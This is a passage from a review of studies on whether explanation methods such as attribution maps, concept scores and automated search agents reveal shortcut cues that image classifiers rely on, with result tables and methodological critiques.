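- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for an image with the cue. A high value is again bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue as well. In a variant, the researchers compared the normal model's map with the ideal map.

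The table gives the values for the hand radiographs. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
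| Tag, normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, clean images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it. Guided Backprop did best, but its maps changed least between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type are insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers. A map that hardly depends on those weights will mark a conspicuous tag whatever the network has learned.

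No method came close to the ideal map for the blur. A blurred background has no sharp outline for a map to highlight, and it covers most of the image.

The evidence on blur is less certain than it looks, however. The paper's appendix lists a second set of similarity values for the same models under an undefined label, and its blur values range from 0.49 to 0.92. Its tag values (0.62 to 0.92) are close to the known-cue values, so both sets probably describe the same measure. If they do, one set of blur values is wrong.

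The results for dog breeds, which the researchers also used in the study with participants, show a different problem. The table compares how closely each model's maps matched the ideal map on photographs that contained the tag.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

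The maps marked the tag about equally well whether or not the model used it, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the model that didn't. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. This may partly explain why forewarned participants with SmoothGrad did not reject the spurious model.

### Did the maps for clean images differ?

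Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the clean-image measure that the maps don't reveal a shortcut the reviewer doesn't know about. But their guide to reading SSIM suggests otherwise. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

Across the three datasets with the tag, the clean-image values for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which by the researchers' guide means that the maps from the spurious and normal models looked rather different. Only Guided Backprop, with values of 0.64 to 0.75, fits the description of a method whose maps hide the problem. For models that relied on the blur, the other three methods had even lower values, so their maps differed more from those of normal models.

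The conclusion could still be right, because two maps can differ for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. For example, two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights can produce different maps. The researchers trained five models of each type, so they could have measured how similar the maps of two normal models are, but they don't report this.

The clean-image measure can't show whether a reviewer had anything to notice without a reference value for the similarity between the maps of two normal models. A similarity of 0.37 between the maps of a normal and a spurious model would be a clear sign that something had changed if two normal models had a similarity of 0.80, but it would show nothing if they also had a similarity of 0.37.

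Even a real difference would be hard to use, because the measure compares a spurious model with a normal one, and a reviewer usually has only the model under review. The reviewer would have to recognise from that model's maps alone that a normal model would have produced different ones.

### Untested concepts and missing segments

The gap was clearer for concept explanations. For the hand radiographs, the researchers gave TCAV six concepts that radiologists inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions in the images. The researchers then compared different models' scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

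TCAV scores for the cue itself revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. Scores for the ordinary concepts alone did not distinguish any spurious model from a normal one. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps because its scores correctly indicated that normal models did not use the cues.

The test may have compared too few scores for its failure to find a difference to be strong evidence. If each set contained one score for each of the six concepts, the test could have detected a difference only if the two sets barely overlapped. But the result also has a simple explanation. Each TCAV score describes one concept, and the method doesn't require the score for "wrist" to change when the model starts using a tag.

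Discovered concepts are meant to avoid this dependence on the user's list, but they can only include what the algorithm separates from the rest of the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that ACE's segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Among 100 tagged radiographs, about 25 would yield a segment containing the tag, and ACE might still group these into a concept. The researchers counted segments but did not check which concepts ACE formed from them. Viewers of ACE's output would probably have seen no concept for the stripe or the blur. CRAFT uses crops instead of segments, so it doesn't need an algorithm to find the cue's outline.

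Training-point ranking could even reassure people about a model that relies on a shortcut. One way to check a ranking is to measure the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the model relied on a shortcut. For a tagged radiograph, the ranking lists other tagged radiographs, all from the class that the tag marks. A reviewer who looked only at the class labels would think the model had learned the class well.

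The blinded participants in the deployment study may therefore have had little to find. If so, their failure is weak evidence of how well people read explanations.

### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They criticise the three similarity measures for being hard to interpret and for using different units for maps, concepts and training images. Instead, they train a second classifier, in place of a human viewer, to determine from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a shortcut.

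They proceeded in four steps for each cue:

1. They trained 100 models on data with a planted cue and 100 on data without it, each from different starting weights.
2. They used 70 models of each type to generate explanations for a set of images, and labelled each explanation as coming from a spurious or a normal model.
3. They trained the second classifier on these labelled explanations.
4. They tested it on new images explained with the remaining 30 models of each type. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

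A score of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing. In principle, the classifier's loss could also measure how much the two sets of explanations differ, because an ideal classifier's average loss, in bits, equals 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. This divergence is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The trained classifiers were usually too far from ideal for their loss to give a good estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

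The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. The explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, lists of influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. Each table cell gives the accuracy for all images, followed by the accuracy for the hardest ones, which lacked the cue and belonged to classes it did not mark.

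| Dataset and cue | Maps | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% / 59.0% | 88.7% / 86.0% | 71.5% / 57.8% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% / 68.9% | 88.1% / 82.9% | 70.7% / 59.6% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% / 61.0% | 79.5% / 70.7% | 74.4% / 65.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% / 100% | 67.5% / 61.5% | 59.5% / 56.2% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% / 99.7% | 86.7% / 84.4% | 72.0% / 63.6% |
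| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% / 98.4% | 70.3% / 64.5% | 56.9% / 56.6% |

All the scores are above 50%, even for the hardest images. On 3dshapes, the maps identified spurious models almost perfectly from images unrelated to the cue. This agrees with the weak similarity Adebayo and colleagues measured between clean-image maps and shows that the differences can be systematic.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the older measures on artificial explanations. Heatmaps of random noise had a known-cue value of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. On clean images, both had values of about 0.99. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found values close to 0 for pairs of random images. SSIM depends on how the images are scaled, which may explain the difference between the two studies. A value that counts as high similarity in one set-up can't be assumed to count as high in another.

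But the second classifier had advantages that a reviewer lacks. It learned from the labelled explanations of 140 models trained for the same task, while a reviewer typically has one model and no labels. It was also trained and tested on the same cue. The training data didn't identify the cue, but it included explanations from 70 models that relied on it. To imitate a reviewer facing an unknown shortcut, a study would have to train the classifier on models that use the square, for example, and test it on models that use the stripe.

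The classifier may not have detected the shortcut itself. Training on images with a planted cue could change a network in many small ways, and any consistent change in its maps would be enough to tell the two groups apart. On 3dshapes, the classifier succeeded with clean images of unrelated shapes, which suggests that it used some general trace of the training. A reviewer could learn from such a trace that something was different, but not what the model relied on.

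Cardozo and colleagues judge that people often could not perceive the information, though they did not test this with participants, and they call for new techniques to extract it. Their scores therefore measure what a program can detect after extensive training, and are a poor guide to which explanation will help a person. Concept explanations scored lowest overall, partly because a short list of concept values contains far less detail than a map, but people may find the list easier to use.

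### Identical maps from different models

Some shortcuts don't show up in a map even if the method works as designed. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a starting image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. If a pixel is black in both images, the difference is 0, so the map assigns it 0 no matter how much the model depends on it.

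People with Integrated Gradients did no better than guessing in the black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues. This could be because the researchers also started from a black image, in which case the map could not have marked the border for either network.

A brighter cue can also cause problems. For example, two hypothetical models might each add an amount to the fracture score that depends on the brightness of one corner of a radiograph. That corner is grey in ordinary radiographs and white in those with a tag.

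| Model | Black corner | Grey corner | White corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Model A gives the same score with and without the tag, so it doesn't rely on the tag. Model B does rely on it, adding 2 points only when the tag is there. For a tagged radiograph, Integrated Gradients adds up the changes in the score as the corner goes from black to white. The total is 2 for both models, and if the models are otherwise the same, their maps are the same too.

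Training would not help a person tell these two maps apart. The problem affects any method that scores the corner only by the difference between its contributions in the image and in the starting image. A reviewer could tell the models apart without an explanation by painting the corner grey and checking whether the score falls. They could also compare the map with one for an untagged radiograph. For either check, they would first need to suspect the corner.

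### Automated searches

Since 2025, several researchers have built systems that search for the cue automatically instead of leaving it to a person. None of the four papers discussed here reports a test with participants among its main results.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the task to a program built on a language model that can read images. The program proposes a cue, creates or edits images to test it, and observes how the tested model's score changes. It then writes a description, such as "relies on a beach background", and checks it on new images that should score high or low if the description is right. If the scores don't match, it starts another round, for at most ten in total. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

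The researchers tested the program on 130 object detectors, each with a known dependence on a cue such as colour, background or the gender of the person next to the object. They created each dependence by combining an existing object detector with a second model that checked for the cue, and lowering the score if the cue was missing. Because the dependence was built in rather than learned from data, the answer key is unusually reliable, but the dependence may be easier to find than one that a network has learned along with many others.

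GPT-4, another language model, then judged whether the program's descriptions or those of three simpler automated methods were closer to the truth. When the dependence was strong, it chose the program's description about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean favoring neither. The program improved over the rounds, but the comparison showed only which description was closer, and the closer one could still be wrong.

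The results for detectors that depend on two cues are more informative about shortcuts. The program found both cues in four of five detectors that required both, but in only one of five where either cue was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped once it had found one. A classifier that recognises a bird by either its shape or the water behind it resembles the second kind of detector, and a search that stopped at the bird's shape would miss the shortcut.

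*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) examines the training images instead of the classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal representation of an image as a long list of numbers, most of which are 0. Each position in the list tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as sand or a necklace. Because the concepts come from CLIP, they don't depend on the classifier under review.

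The method tests whether a concept is suspicious by hiding the part of the image where the concept is active and, separately, hiding everything else. If CLIP still recognises a sea turtle without the sand but not from the sand alone, the method treats sand as context. If sand is also unusually common among turtle pictures, the method flags it as a bias. Choi and Lim report that about 75% of the leatherback turtle pictures in ImageNet show a beach.

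They tested the method on datasets with known biases by retrieving the ten images most strongly associated with a flagged concept and counting how many contained the true cue. For the bird and face datasets, all of them did. On NICO++, a harder dataset of objects in varied surroundings, the share was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

Because the method looks for biases in the data, it can find one even if no test image breaks the pattern. But it can't show whether a particular classifier uses the bias. For example, Kim and colleagues' cab classifiers relied on the picture although every caption was correct. The method would probably also miss the colour bias in Two4Two. Hiding the region where the colour appears would hide the whole animal, so the method would count the colour as part of what defines the animal.

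The factorisation in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* examines the classifier itself, but the automated checks compared the directions it found with a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

### A discovery target fixed in advance

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, set a target before running the search, which few studies in this area do. The system works in four steps:

1. For each class, it collects the images that the classifier gets wrong or is least sure about, and the training images that it gets right with the most confidence.
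2. It compares the two groups, using captions and a list of concepts, to find what is more common in one than in the other.
3. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "a sea background", and drops those that describe the object itself.
4. The system adds or removes the suspected cue in images and measures how much the classifier's score changes, compared with edits that shouldn't matter.

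Alavi fixed a list of keywords for each dataset in advance. The target was to confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets, with at least half of the confirmed hypotheses naming a true shortcut. In the one run that covered all five datasets, the system succeeded on two under the strict rule and on four under a more lenient rule that ignored plural endings. The original plan included both rules but made the strict one the main rule, so the system missed its target.

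Most of the gap arose because the keyword lists contained "watermark" and "animal", while the system wrote "watermarks" and "animals". A person would have understood these hypotheses immediately, so the strict score probably underestimates how useful they are. The keyword score also doesn't measure whether people would pick the right hypothesis from a list that includes wrong ones.

In the face dataset, few of the men in the training images were blond, so a classifier trained to recognise blond hair relied on gender. The step that summarised captions never listed gender, because its prompt was limited to differences in the setting and excluded the identity of the main object. But gender did come up in every run of the separate comparison with a list of concepts.

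Overlapping features also made the gender hypothesis hard to test, because the system had to make a person look more or less like a man without changing the hair. In a check, 11 of 33 such edits had changed the hair colour or the person, so the system dropped the hypothesis about men and kept one about beards.

The system also raised false alarms at first, wrongly confirming 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. Comparing every suspected cue with a placebo removed these errors without losing any real shortcuts, but Alavi added this comparison only after seeing the results.

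One of Alavi's experiments also matters for how researchers build answer keys. A network learned to distinguish cats from dogs using images with eight planted cues, all of which pointed to the same answer. A test that changed one cue at a time and counted how often the label changed found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven cues kept the label the same. A test that measured the change in the score found all eight. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues also counts changed labels, which works for a model with one dominant cue but could miss the problem in a model with several weaker shortcuts.
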